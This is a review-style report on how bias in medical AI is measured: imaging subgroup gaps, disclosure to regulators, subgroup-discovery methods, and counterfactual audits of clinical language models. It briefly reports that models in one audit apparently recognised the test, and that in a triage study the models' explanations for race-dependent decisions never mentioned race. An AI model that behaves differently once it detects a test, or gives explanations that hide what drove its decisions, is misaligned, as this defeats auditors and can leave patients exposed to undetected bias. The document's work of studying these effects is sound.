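Choosing test cases cleverly might reduce the number needed. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose an algorithm that selects each new case based on the model's earlier answers. However, it estimates how often a model flags members of each group, which doesn't require knowing who is ill. Comparing the model's sensitivity between groups would still require confirmed diagnoses.

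### Why a gap in scores may not be bias

Even with enough patients to measure a performance gap between groups reliably, a developer can misread it. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider an ideal model that returns each patient's true risk, given everything in the data. They examine several ways in which groups can differ, and in each case this ideal model can score better in some groups than in others.

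An invented example shows why. Suppose that, at any age, 80% of people with clear signs on a scan have a disease and 5% of people with faint signs do. The model predicts exactly these risks, and the hospital flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. The table describes 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people.

| | Clear signs | Faint signs | Diseased | Diseased and flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
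|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 200 | 800 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 95% |
| Younger | 40 | 960 | 80 | 32 | 40% | 99% |

The model estimates everyone's risk correctly and treats people with the same signs alike. Its sensitivity is half as high in younger people as in older people because most younger people with the disease show only faint signs. Retraining on the same scans would not fix this, though a better scan might. The developer could equalise sensitivity by ignoring half of the older people with clear signs, but 80 older patients would then lose a correct diagnosis without any benefit to younger patients.

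To separate such cases from real failures, Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled evaluation. The tester picks a variable that might explain the gap, here the type of signs, and weights the whole test population so that this variable has the same distribution as in the subgroup. The tester then calculates

T = performance in the subgroup − performance in the weighted population.

Weighting all 2,000 people to match the younger group's mix of 4% clear and 96% faint signs gives a sensitivity of 40%. T is then zero, so the mix of signs explains the whole gap. If the model had also flagged younger people with clear signs less often than older people with clear signs, T would be negative.

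The right variable to weight by depends on how the groups differ, which the tester has to know or assume. Weighting by the patients' features works if patients with the same features have the same risk in every group, as in the example. Weighting by the diagnosis works if the disease looks the same in every group and only its frequency differs, provided the model doesn't take group membership as an input. If neither assumption holds, the tester can weight by the model's own risk score. This checks whether patients with the same score are equally sick, which is the test Obermeyer and colleagues applied to the care-management algorithm.

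A T of zero doesn't show that the model is good, because a badly trained model will also give zero if it makes the same mistakes for everyone with the same signs, even if those signs are much more common in one group. X-rays add another difficulty because they reveal so much about a patient's race. When the inputs nearly identify the group, weighting by all of them makes an ideal model's gaps disappear, whatever caused the groups to differ.

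A model can also score equally well on two groups and still be wrong about one of them. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two groups of 1,000 have a disease, but half of the diseased people in the second group never reach the hospital that supplies the data. The hospital's records then cover 900 people from the second group, of whom 100, or 11%, have the disease. A model that estimates an average risk of 20% for the first group and 11% for the second will match the disease rates in the test data, yet it understates the second group's real risk by almost half. Pfohl and colleagues stress that testers cannot detect this kind of selection from the recorded data alone. To detect it, testers need outside knowledge of who is missing.

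### What developers disclose

Hospitals and patients can rarely check any of this themselves, because developers publish little about their tests. Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. The public summaries described the demographic make-up of the test patients for 4.5% of the devices and gave results by subgroup for 8.7%. The share with subgroup results rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones.

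*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reviewed the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found that 43.5% of the summaries reported the patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity. These figures suggest further progress, although the two reviews may have counted differently. The progress is also in describing the patients, which is easier than reporting how well the device worked in each group.

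Some devices reach the market without new tests on patients. Nearly all the devices in Lin and colleagues' review came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of orthopaedic device applications reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier device.

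Few published studies fill this gap by reporting results for subgroups of patients. Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 also gave the product's results for the same groups, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to report results by subgroup, and the researchers found no sign that manufacturer funding made a difference. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no published results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the Japanese-approved products in its sample.

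Evidence about patients' health is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as survival or serious illness. Nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis, and three of those nine covered race or ethnicity. The real numbers may be higher, because the search relied on trial identifiers in the FDA's summaries.

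A public summary may omit a test that the manufacturer ran, since regulators can see material that the public cannot. But researchers who have looked for disparities have sometimes found them. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a systematic review of US imaging tools, found several whose diagnostic performance differed between racial and ethnic groups.

### What regulators ask for

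In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers both the application to sell a device and its management afterwards. It recommends that developers test on data that represent the intended patients and report performance by subgroup. Such guidance does not bind developers. The draft also came later than the FDA's target of September 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

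FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers updates. A manufacturer can describe future changes to a model in its original application, along with the tests each change must pass, and then make them without applying again. Of the devices authorised in 2024, 16.7% had such a plan. Retraining can change a model's errors without changing its overall score, so these tests may miss a new bias unless they include results by subgroup.

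Rules for language models are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. The agency also lists AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it is law. It treats most AI medical devices as high-risk systems. Their developers must check training and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and must take steps to reduce any they find. The original text applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

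### Testing at other hospitals

Many researchers would recommend external validation, which means testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. It catches much of what an ordinary test misses. For example, the images from Indiana exposed the weakness of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model, and photographs from an unfamiliar camera revealed differences between the ten retinal models that the ordinary test had not shown. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had deployed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

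The choice of hospitals limits what a developer can learn from testing. Lin and colleagues found a median of four test sites among the devices whose summaries gave a number, and Abulibdeh and colleagues note that most trials took place in single academic centres or well-funded health systems. A shortcut that works at all of those sites may still fail in a rural clinic with older scanners. Even approved products can perform differently on different scanners. In the Japanese review, one lung nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the manufacturer.

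External validation can also miss bias when results are averaged across all patients. All 545 studies reviewed by Walston and colleagues tested a product on outside patients, but most gave no results by subgroup. Pooling data from several hospitals can provide the missing subgroup figures, but only if all the hospitals record the same patient attributes and the developer analyses them.

Errors that hospitals share are the hardest to catch by testing a model at a new hospital. If doctors everywhere tend to miss a disease in the same group of patients, the new hospital's labels will match the model's mistakes. The pulse oximeter's error on dark skin likewise occurs at every hospital that uses the device.

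## Can testers find affected patient groups that nobody recorded?

To report results for a subgroup, testers need a record of which patients belong to it. Hospitals routinely record age and sex, but they seldom note when an X-ray shows a pacemaker. A subgroup is hidden if a model performs differently on it but no recorded attribute identifies it. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They expected models to do worse on a subgroup that is rare, has less accurate labels, shows only subtle signs of disease, or lacks a shortcut that the model relies on in other patients.

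The chest drain on X-rays of collapsed lungs, mentioned earlier, is such a shortcut. In a 2019 preprint of the paper, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist looked through the cases it had missed and noticed that many showed no drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed-lung case in the test set by whether it showed a drain, and 80% did. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

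Testers who inspect errors by hand find only patterns that are visible to a person and common enough to notice. They can instead list the important variants of a disease in advance and label them in the test set. The researchers did this and found that a hip fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% detected only 90.0% of subtle fractures. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon want professional bodies to write such lists for regulators, though they concede that there are always more subgroups to add.

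An algorithm can also sort images into groups without a predefined list. The 2019 preprint tested a simple version that clustered images of collapsed lungs by the features the model had learned. Drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in a cluster with few. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method barely separated the subgroups the researchers already knew.

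### How subgroup discovery works

Most later work builds on DOMINO (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a method designed to find groups of similar cases on which a model often fails. An outside model first turns each image into a list of features, and images that look alike get similar lists. This helps because the outside model may register a cable or tube that the tested model ignores. A standard statistical method then shortens the list, and the tester adds the tested model's prediction for the image.

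The tester next fits a mixture model, which assumes that the images come from a fixed number of groups, each with its own typical features and predictions. The algorithm starts with a rough description of each group, estimates how well each image fits each group, updates the descriptions, and repeats until the descriptions stop improving. The tester then measures the tested model's performance in each group and looks for what the group's members have in common.

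A weight called γ (gamma) sets how much the predictions count. An image's fit to a group is

size of the group × match of the features × (match of the prediction)^γ,

and the algorithm seeks the groups that best fit all the images together. Suppose that an image's features are 20 times as probable in one group as in another of equal size, but its prediction is 1.5 times as probable in the second. With γ = 1, the first group is the better fit by about 13 to 1. With γ = 10, the advantage in the prediction grows to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the second group is the better fit by about 3 to 1. A low γ therefore produces groups of images that look alike. A high γ produces groups that received similar predictions, which tends to widen the gaps in performance.

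Eyuboglu and colleagues tested DOMINO on 1,235 tasks in which they knew which subgroup the model failed on. The tasks used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. DOMINO found the subgroup in 36% of the tasks, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers warn that tools like DOMINO could give developers "a false sense of security", since a model may be failing on subgroups that the tool has missed.

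Labelling errors seem especially hard to find this way. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained chest X-ray models with three kinds of planted weakness. They ran a version of DOMINO and took the ten most typical images from the best of up to five groups. The table shows how many of the ten belonged to the affected subgroup, compared with that subgroup's share of all the model's errors.

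| Planted weakness | Ten most typical images | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 57% | 47% |
| Rare subgroup | 62% | 30% |
| Wrong training labels in one subgroup | 67% | 67% |

For wrong labels, the algorithm did no better than picking errors at random. It improved when the affected subgroup made up 30% of the test images instead of 20%, but a tester can't assume a hidden subgroup will be that large.

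### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest trial on a clinical task. The researchers used 223,228 chest X-rays from a public dataset with unusually rich records. They trained a model on 178,684 of them to detect an enlarged heart, used another 22,263 to form 15 groups, and measured performance on the remaining 22,281. The outside model was CLIP, which was trained on ordinary pictures and captions.

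The original DOMINO includes each image's true label in the clustering, so that each group contains one type of error, such as false alarms. Bissoto and colleagues left the label out, which lets a hospital assign new patients to a group before anyone knows the diagnosis, but measuring performance still requires labels.

Across all test images, the model's sensitivity was 0.47 and its specificity 0.94. The table compares the discovered groups with 17 groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray.

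| | Recorded attributes | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from the rest | 6 of 17 | 7 of 15 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.90 as the highest accuracy among the discovered groups, but the text and the detailed results give 0.92.)

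The researchers described each group by the recorded attributes that were clearly more or less common in it than in the other images. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices distinguished the groups most. Sex was mildly associated with five groups, and only one ethnic category was associated with any. Four groups show the range of results.

| Group | What its members tend to share | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
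|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | High body-mass index (BMI), male | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| A5 | High scores from the model | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A6 | No strong association found | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| A10 | Pacemaker, high scores, X-ray taken from behind | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

In A0 the model missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts. The margin of error on its sensitivity there is ±0.10, which suggests that only a few dozen patients in A0 had the condition. In A10 the model raised too many false alarms. It ranked patients about as well as elsewhere (an AUROC of 0.87), but many patients without the condition scored above the shared threshold, as they would if a pacemaker raised the score.

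The recorded attributes did not explain the high scores in group A5, and none clearly distinguished group A6. Two other groups had similar recorded profiles, with medical devices in both, but the model's sensitivity was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other.

Because nobody knows the true hidden subgroups in real data, Bissoto and colleagues also ran a test with known ones. They added two artefacts to the X-rays, a hospital tag in the corner and bright vertical lines. Each appeared on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. They trained a new model on these images and ran the algorithm without telling it about either artefact. It produced separate groups for all four combinations (neither, tag only, lines only, both), and the accuracies in these groups matched those in the true subgroups. The tag caused a larger gap in accuracy than the lines did, and a tester who knew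 only about the lines would have missed it.

This is a success, but with an artefact that is easy to see and strongly tied to the label. In an earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) also tried weaker skews, down to 60% and 40%. Neither study tested a skew as weak as 55% and 45%, which still changed 3 decisions in 100 in the example given earlier.

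### Does the clustering create the gaps?

Part of the spread between the discovered groups would appear even if no hidden subgroups existed, because the algorithm groups images partly by the model's predictions. In the extreme case, a tester would sort the images by the model's answer alone. About 15% of the test patients had an enlarged heart, judging by the overall accuracy. At that rate, and with the model's overall sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 test patients would divide as follows.

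| | Enlarged heart | Normal heart | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 51 | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| Not flagged | 80 | 799 | 91% | 0% | 100% |

We can't learn anything about who the patients are from these two groups, yet the accuracies are close to the extremes of 61% and 92% that Bissoto and colleagues found. The first row looks very much like A5. The 2025 study may contain another case, a group of 738 skin lesions on which the model's accuracy was 5%. Since 721 of the lesions were benign, the model must have raised false alarms on nearly all of those, and the clustering may simply have grouped its false alarms.

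Bissoto and colleagues address a related objection, that accuracy varies because the disease is more common in some groups than in others. They reply that sensitivity, specificity and AUROC also differed between groups, and that these don't depend on how common the disease is. This answers the point about prevalence, but sorting by prediction directly changes sensitivity and specificity. It can also lower the AUROC, since patients with similar scores are harder to rank. The study compared each discovered group with all the other images. A stricter test would compare it with random groups that have the same mix of scores.

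*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) provides stronger evidence that hidden subgroups exist. The study ignored predictions and clustered X-rays only by their balance of coarse and fine detail, which depends on such things as sharpness and noise. It compared the spread in AUROC between clusters with the spread between random groups of the same sizes and with the same share of diseased patients. The spread between clusters was consistently larger, at times nearly twice as large. Because the random groups showed at least half as much spread as the clusters, a tester who skips this comparison will overstate the gaps. The images came from four datasets, so some clusters may partly reflect the hospital they came from.

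### From a group to an explanation

The groups also depend on which outside model supplies the features. Bissoto and colleagues repeated their analysis with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. The gaps were about as large, but the groups had different members. Four of the 15 groups were now associated with lung disease, compared with none when they used CLIP. One consisted of older patients and had a sensitivity of 0.17. No group was linked to high BMI any more. Both analyses found a group with many pacemakers and one with almost only high scores.

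Peer reviewers of the 2025 study had raised this dependence and asked for group sizes and significance tests. Bissoto and colleagues replied that DOMINO was known to work well with CLIP, and that comparing two models of the same design isolates the effect of medical training data. The 2026 study included the group sizes and tests, and suggested combining several outside models.

Even when a group is stable, describing it by its members' common traits can mislead. Members of A0, for example, tended to be men with a high BMI, but the model's sensitivity was no worse than average for all men (0.48) or for all patients with a BMI above 40 (0.47). The study doesn't report results for all high-BMI men, so it doesn't show that the model fails on them in general. Bissoto and colleagues still suggest that doctors assess patients with these characteristics by hand.

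*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people draw the wrong conclusion. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of everyday photographs and asked them to describe where a model failed. They checked each description on other photographs that matched it, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower. Of the descriptions based on DOMINO's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 35% of those based on random errors. The number of images in a group that matched the description did not predict whether it was correct. The researchers suspect that such algorithms pick out the errors within a larger category, which makes the whole category look worse than it is. Three students saw each group, and across DOMINO and a second algorithm, all three agreed on the interpretation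 for only 25% of the groups.

A tester can avoid some of this guesswork by choosing the attributes beforehand. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small set of images with full records to train a program that estimates missing attributes, such as age band or image quality, from the image itself. The resulting groups have clear names, but the method can't find a problem affecting patients with pacemakers unless pacemakers are among the chosen attributes.

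It is more reliable to treat a discovered group as a hypothesis and test it. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) did this for a gap between men and women in the detection of collapsed lungs, which earlier researchers had not explained. The groups they discovered suggested that chest drains might explain the gap, and drains were more common in men in parts of the data. When they built a test set with equal shares of drains in both sexes, the gap was no longer significant. For another lung condition, they used the groups to find a shortcut they had not known about, the cables of heart monitors. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst-performing group and 10% of those from the best-performing group.

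Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that the associations they found don't establish causes. They argue that a group can be useful without an explanation, because a hospital can send patients in that group to a specialist and developers can use the group as a difficult test set.

They also tried to correct the pacemaker problem by retraining the model with a method that focuses on the worst-performing group, using membership of A10 as the only group label. On pacemaker cases, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They did not use the pacemaker labels in training or tuning, so the test was fair, but it covered only 200 images. Even with the most favourable split, 100 enlarged hearts and 100 normal ones, each figure would have a margin of error of about six points. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise,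 but they report no margin of error for the gain.

A10 was also an imperfect stand-in for pacemakers, because it missed some images that showed one and its members shared other features. That may matter a great deal, because Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that the choice of subgroups can "make or break" such retraining. They advise developers to consider what might be causing a bias before correcting for whichever group performs worst.

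## How is bias measured in clinical language models, and how much of it is noise?

Testers can measure bias in a language model by editing the text it reads. In a counterfactual test, they give the model the same case twice with only one patient attribute changed, such as "a 47-year-old White male" and "a 47-year-old Black male", and compare the answers. The symptoms and measurements stay the same, so a difference in health can't explain a difference in the answers. This makes the test more direct than comparing real groups of patients, which may differ in health as well as in the attribute of interest.

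### What changing one attribute can show

According to *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, if a model diagnoses two versions of a text that differ in one attribute differently, the changed attribute caused the difference, although the test can't show why the model reacted to it. This reasoning holds for a model that always gives the same answer to the same text. But most language models choose their words partly at random, so the two answers can also differ by chance.

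The test doesn't show which answer is right, so a model that undertreats everyone equally passes. If a model rates one version as urgent and the other as able to wait, you would need a doctor's judgment or the patient's later health to tell which rating was wrong.

Some attributes are also medically relevant. A woman with abdominal pain may be pregnant, so a good doctor would sometimes order different tests for her than for a man. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which differences to accept. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists the differences it accepts. For example, it allows earlier follow-up for patients with limited English, but never allows pain relief to differ because of insurance.

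### Two large audits

One of the largest audits, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for others. The patterns remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

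In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Each model assigned children in an emergency department to one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), where 1 is the most urgent. The researchers recorded each model's answers for 352 real cases, then asked again after adding one line that gave a detail such as the patient's race or insurance status. They told the models to ignore such details. The researchers dropped one model from the comparison because it gave the same answer in all five repeated runs for only 3.7% of cases.

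The table shows how often the other nine kept their answer when the added line gave the patient's race or language. The second set of cases came from training material in the style of the ESI handbook. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of adjustable internal numbers.)

| Model | Type | Same answer, real cases | Same answer, handbook cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned for triage | 95% | 96% |
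| MedLLaMA2-7B | Medical | 89% | 97% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | Medical | 87% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | General | 77% | 89% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | Medical | 60% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 47% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 42% | 73% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | Medical | 28% | 25% |

Neither medical training nor model size guaranteed stable answers. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on triage cases produced the largest change. The fine-tuned model also kept its answer in 96% of handbook cases when the added line concerned income, insurance or housing.

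A model can reach such a figure by ignoring everything added to a case, so the researchers also added details that should change the answer. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure on arrival, the fine-tuned model chose a more urgent level in every case, and the original Qwen2.5-7B did so in 86% of cases. They report this check only for these two models, so MedLLaMA2-7B may have been stable because it ignored the extra line.

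The 96% is weaker evidence of how the model would handle new cases if the external test reused any cases from fine-tuning. The paper reports 245 handbook-style cases for each and doesn't state that they are different cases. This doesn't affect the 95% on real cases.

Part of the sensitivity also comes from adding any line at all. The original Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 16% of cases when the line described the patient as White and in 19% when it described the patient as Black. Only the difference between these two rates can reflect race.

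### A model that disagrees with itself

Aljohani and colleagues turned off the model's random choice of words. Many systems in use leave it on, so anyone testing them for bias also needs to know how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated.

Suppose a model recommends an opioid for a certain patient 70% of the time. If a tester runs the same text twice, the chance of "yes" then "no" is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, and the chance of "no" then "yes" is also 21%, so the two answers differ in 42% of pairs even without bias. Now suppose the model is biased and recommends the drug 75% of the time for patients in group A and 65% of the time for otherwise identical patients in group B. The table shows what a tester would expect from 10,000 pairs.

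| | No bias (70% and 70%) | Bias (75% and 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only patient A gets the drug | 2,100 | 2,625 |
| Only patient B gets the drug | 2,100 | 1,625 |
| Pairs with different answers | 4,200 (42%) | 4,250 (42.5%) |
| A's total minus B's | 0 | 1,000 (10 points) |

Audits often report the flip rate (third row), which barely changes because the bias adds flips in one direction and removes almost as many in the other. The signed difference (last row) accounts for direction, so it shows the full ten points.

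Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the general rule for a yes-or-no decision:

expected flip rate = average of the two groups' floors + δ²,

where a group's floor is how often the model disagrees with itself on that group's version, and δ is the difference between the two probabilities. Here the floors are 37.5% for A and 45.5% for B, which average 41.5%, and δ² is 0.1² = 1%. The square is what makes small biases so hard to see in a flip rate.

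A tester who measures the floor for only one group can be badly misled. The same bias, with a flip rate of 42.5%, looks five points above chance when compared with A's floor and three points below chance when compared with B's.

The flip rate also needs far more data than the signed difference. If every case behaved like this one, a tester would need about 38,000 pairs to distinguish a flip rate of 42.5% from a floor of 41.5%, but only about 330 pairs to detect the signed difference.

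Even when a model's answers aren't random, the flip rate alone can hide bias because it doesn't show the direction of the changes. In the triage audit, the original Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer almost as often when the added line mentioned homelessness or unstable housing (18.2% of cases) as when it mentioned stable housing (18.8%). But with stable housing, nearly all the changes were towards less urgent care (18.2% of cases, against 0.6% towards more urgent care). With homelessness or unstable housing, most were towards more urgent care (15.6% against 2.6%).

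### How large is the noise?

In August and September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often six models changed their decisions when given the same text again, a rate they call a model's "instability floor". They wrote 16 emergency and hospital cases and had each model work through every case in five steps: triage, ordering tests, reassessing the patient, prescribing and writing up. They repeated the whole process ten times with identical text (six times for one model) and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions.

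Claude Haiku 4.5, the main model, gave different answers to the same question in 8.7% of comparisons between repeated runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The higher rate may partly reflect a vague question, since the researchers gave the model no criteria for caution. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model gave the same answer all ten times, so the noise came from the other 21.

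Across the six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini. These are the two smallest models whose size is public, so size didn't predict the floor here. A tester has to measure the floor for each model, and preferably for each decision.

The randomness can be only partly removed. It is controlled by a setting called temperature, and at zero a model should always pick the most probable next word. At that setting, three of the four models that the team ran on its own computer gave the same answers on repeated runs, while the fourth model's answers still differed in 2.7% of comparisons. A seventh model, run on a company's servers, had a floor of 2.3% even at zero. Taking the majority answer of five runs lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's floor by 39%.

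A hospital also learns little from testing a system at temperature zero if it will run that system with randomness. In the simplest case, where the model picks one of two options, a shift in one option's probability from 51% to 49% would reverse the model's answer every time at temperature zero, but a shift from 75% to 65% would never change it. The audit would therefore exaggerate the 2-point bias and miss the 10-point one.

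Sixteen invented cases are few, and the intervals around most single decisions are wide. The team could not set or record the temperature of the two Claude models, and it measured the floor for only one patient description. The study also makes no claim about bias. In a small pilot with 24 decisions, changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid changed six of them, which might have looked like a finding, but repeating the identical description changed five. (The researchers later found that they had worded one prompt differently in the comparison version, so even these figures are unreliable.)

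Signed differences can also miss bias that raises the probability of a decision in some cases and lowers it in others. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which a patient's group raised the probability of a decision by ten percentage points in every case. A signed test detected this bias in 94% of audits with 300 cases and 44% of audits with 100. When the shift was ten points up in half the cases and ten points down in the rest, the test detected it in only 5% of audits, even with 300 cases. Testers who suspect opposite effects have to run each case many times and examine the cases separately.

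Published flip rates are hard to interpret without a noise floor. An earlier audit by Young and Matthews found that changing a patient's gender altered the triage decisions of five commercial models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. The low end is well within the range of floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured and the high end is far above it, but the two studies tested different models on different tasks. In the *Nature Medicine* audit, Omar and colleagues ran 100 of their cases five times and found no significant difference between repetitions, but that check covers the overall pattern of answers, which can stay the same while many individual answers change.

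### Audits that found no difference

Some differences are too small to detect above the measured noise. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on six acute-pain cases and 50 clinician-written cases. They varied race and sex, either by stating them or by giving the patient a name typical of one group, and compared each patient with a White man in the same case. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 differences was significant after correction, and every difference in estimated pain was less than one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

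The result is weaker for opioids, where the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients were offered them. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity, since the White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications and cases differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. However, the ranking test for triage could not reliably detect a shift smaller than 0.23 places in a list of four. That threshold is more than three times the largest effect found in an earlier study of charitable aid.

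The models may also have recognised the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them identical profiles under different names and later asked what the request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. When the profiles also differed in quality, only 2% did. List order also affected the rankings, with the first candidate gaining 0.11 places on average, roughly equal to or larger than any effect of race.

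Other details of a test can change its result. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, the number of significant race and sex differences depended on how the researchers worded the instructions, though accuracy did not differ significantly. A hospital should therefore test a model with the instructions and settings it plans to use.

### Teams of models

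*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), the study of 20 teams of models mentioned earlier, did find a consistent difference by race. In each team, five copies of the same model first answered separately, then read some or all of the others' answers over two rounds. A final step combined their answers into one decision.

Before any discussion, changing the patient's race from White to Black altered the triage level in 574 of 7,200 readings, or 8%. Noise could easily produce that many changes, but it would split them about evenly between more and less urgent, and the Black patient was rated more urgent in 462 of the 574. The readings repeat the same 120 cases and the researchers ran no significance tests, so these counts overstate the strength of the evidence, though the changes went mostly in the same direction in all five models.

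After discussion, all 20 teams rated the Black patient more urgent on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. This is the opposite of the undertreatment that researchers have documented in human care. Wang and colleagues still count the gap as harmful, because it makes the urgency rating depend on a patient's identity and uses up limited emergency capacity.

The usual checks would miss this bias. Wang and colleagues compared the teams' decisions with reference triage levels for 60 of the cases, and in every team the average error for the Black and White versions differed by less than 0.05 of a level. Comparing the average urgency of real Black and White patients would not help much either. If triage levels typically vary by 0.8 of a level between patients, a tester would need about 4,000 patients in each group to detect a gap of 0.05, and the gap could still be due to one group being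 sicker. Reading the models' explanations would not expose the bias. In a rerun with two of the models, 1,983 written explanations accompanied decisions that differed by race, and none of them mentioned race.

The evidence that discussion makes the bias worse is weak. The gap grew in 12 of the 20 teams, but the average gap across all 20 was 0.044 both before and after discussion. Wang and colleagues also report that which arrangement widened the gap depended on the model. Much of that variation may be noise, since Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four sets of runs before discussion, when the arrangement could not have had any effect.

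Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or removing race from its text, changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the models' earlier answers reflected race. Warning every model about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. Removing race from the text that all the models read eliminated the gap by definition and changed accuracy little, but real records can reveal race in other ways.

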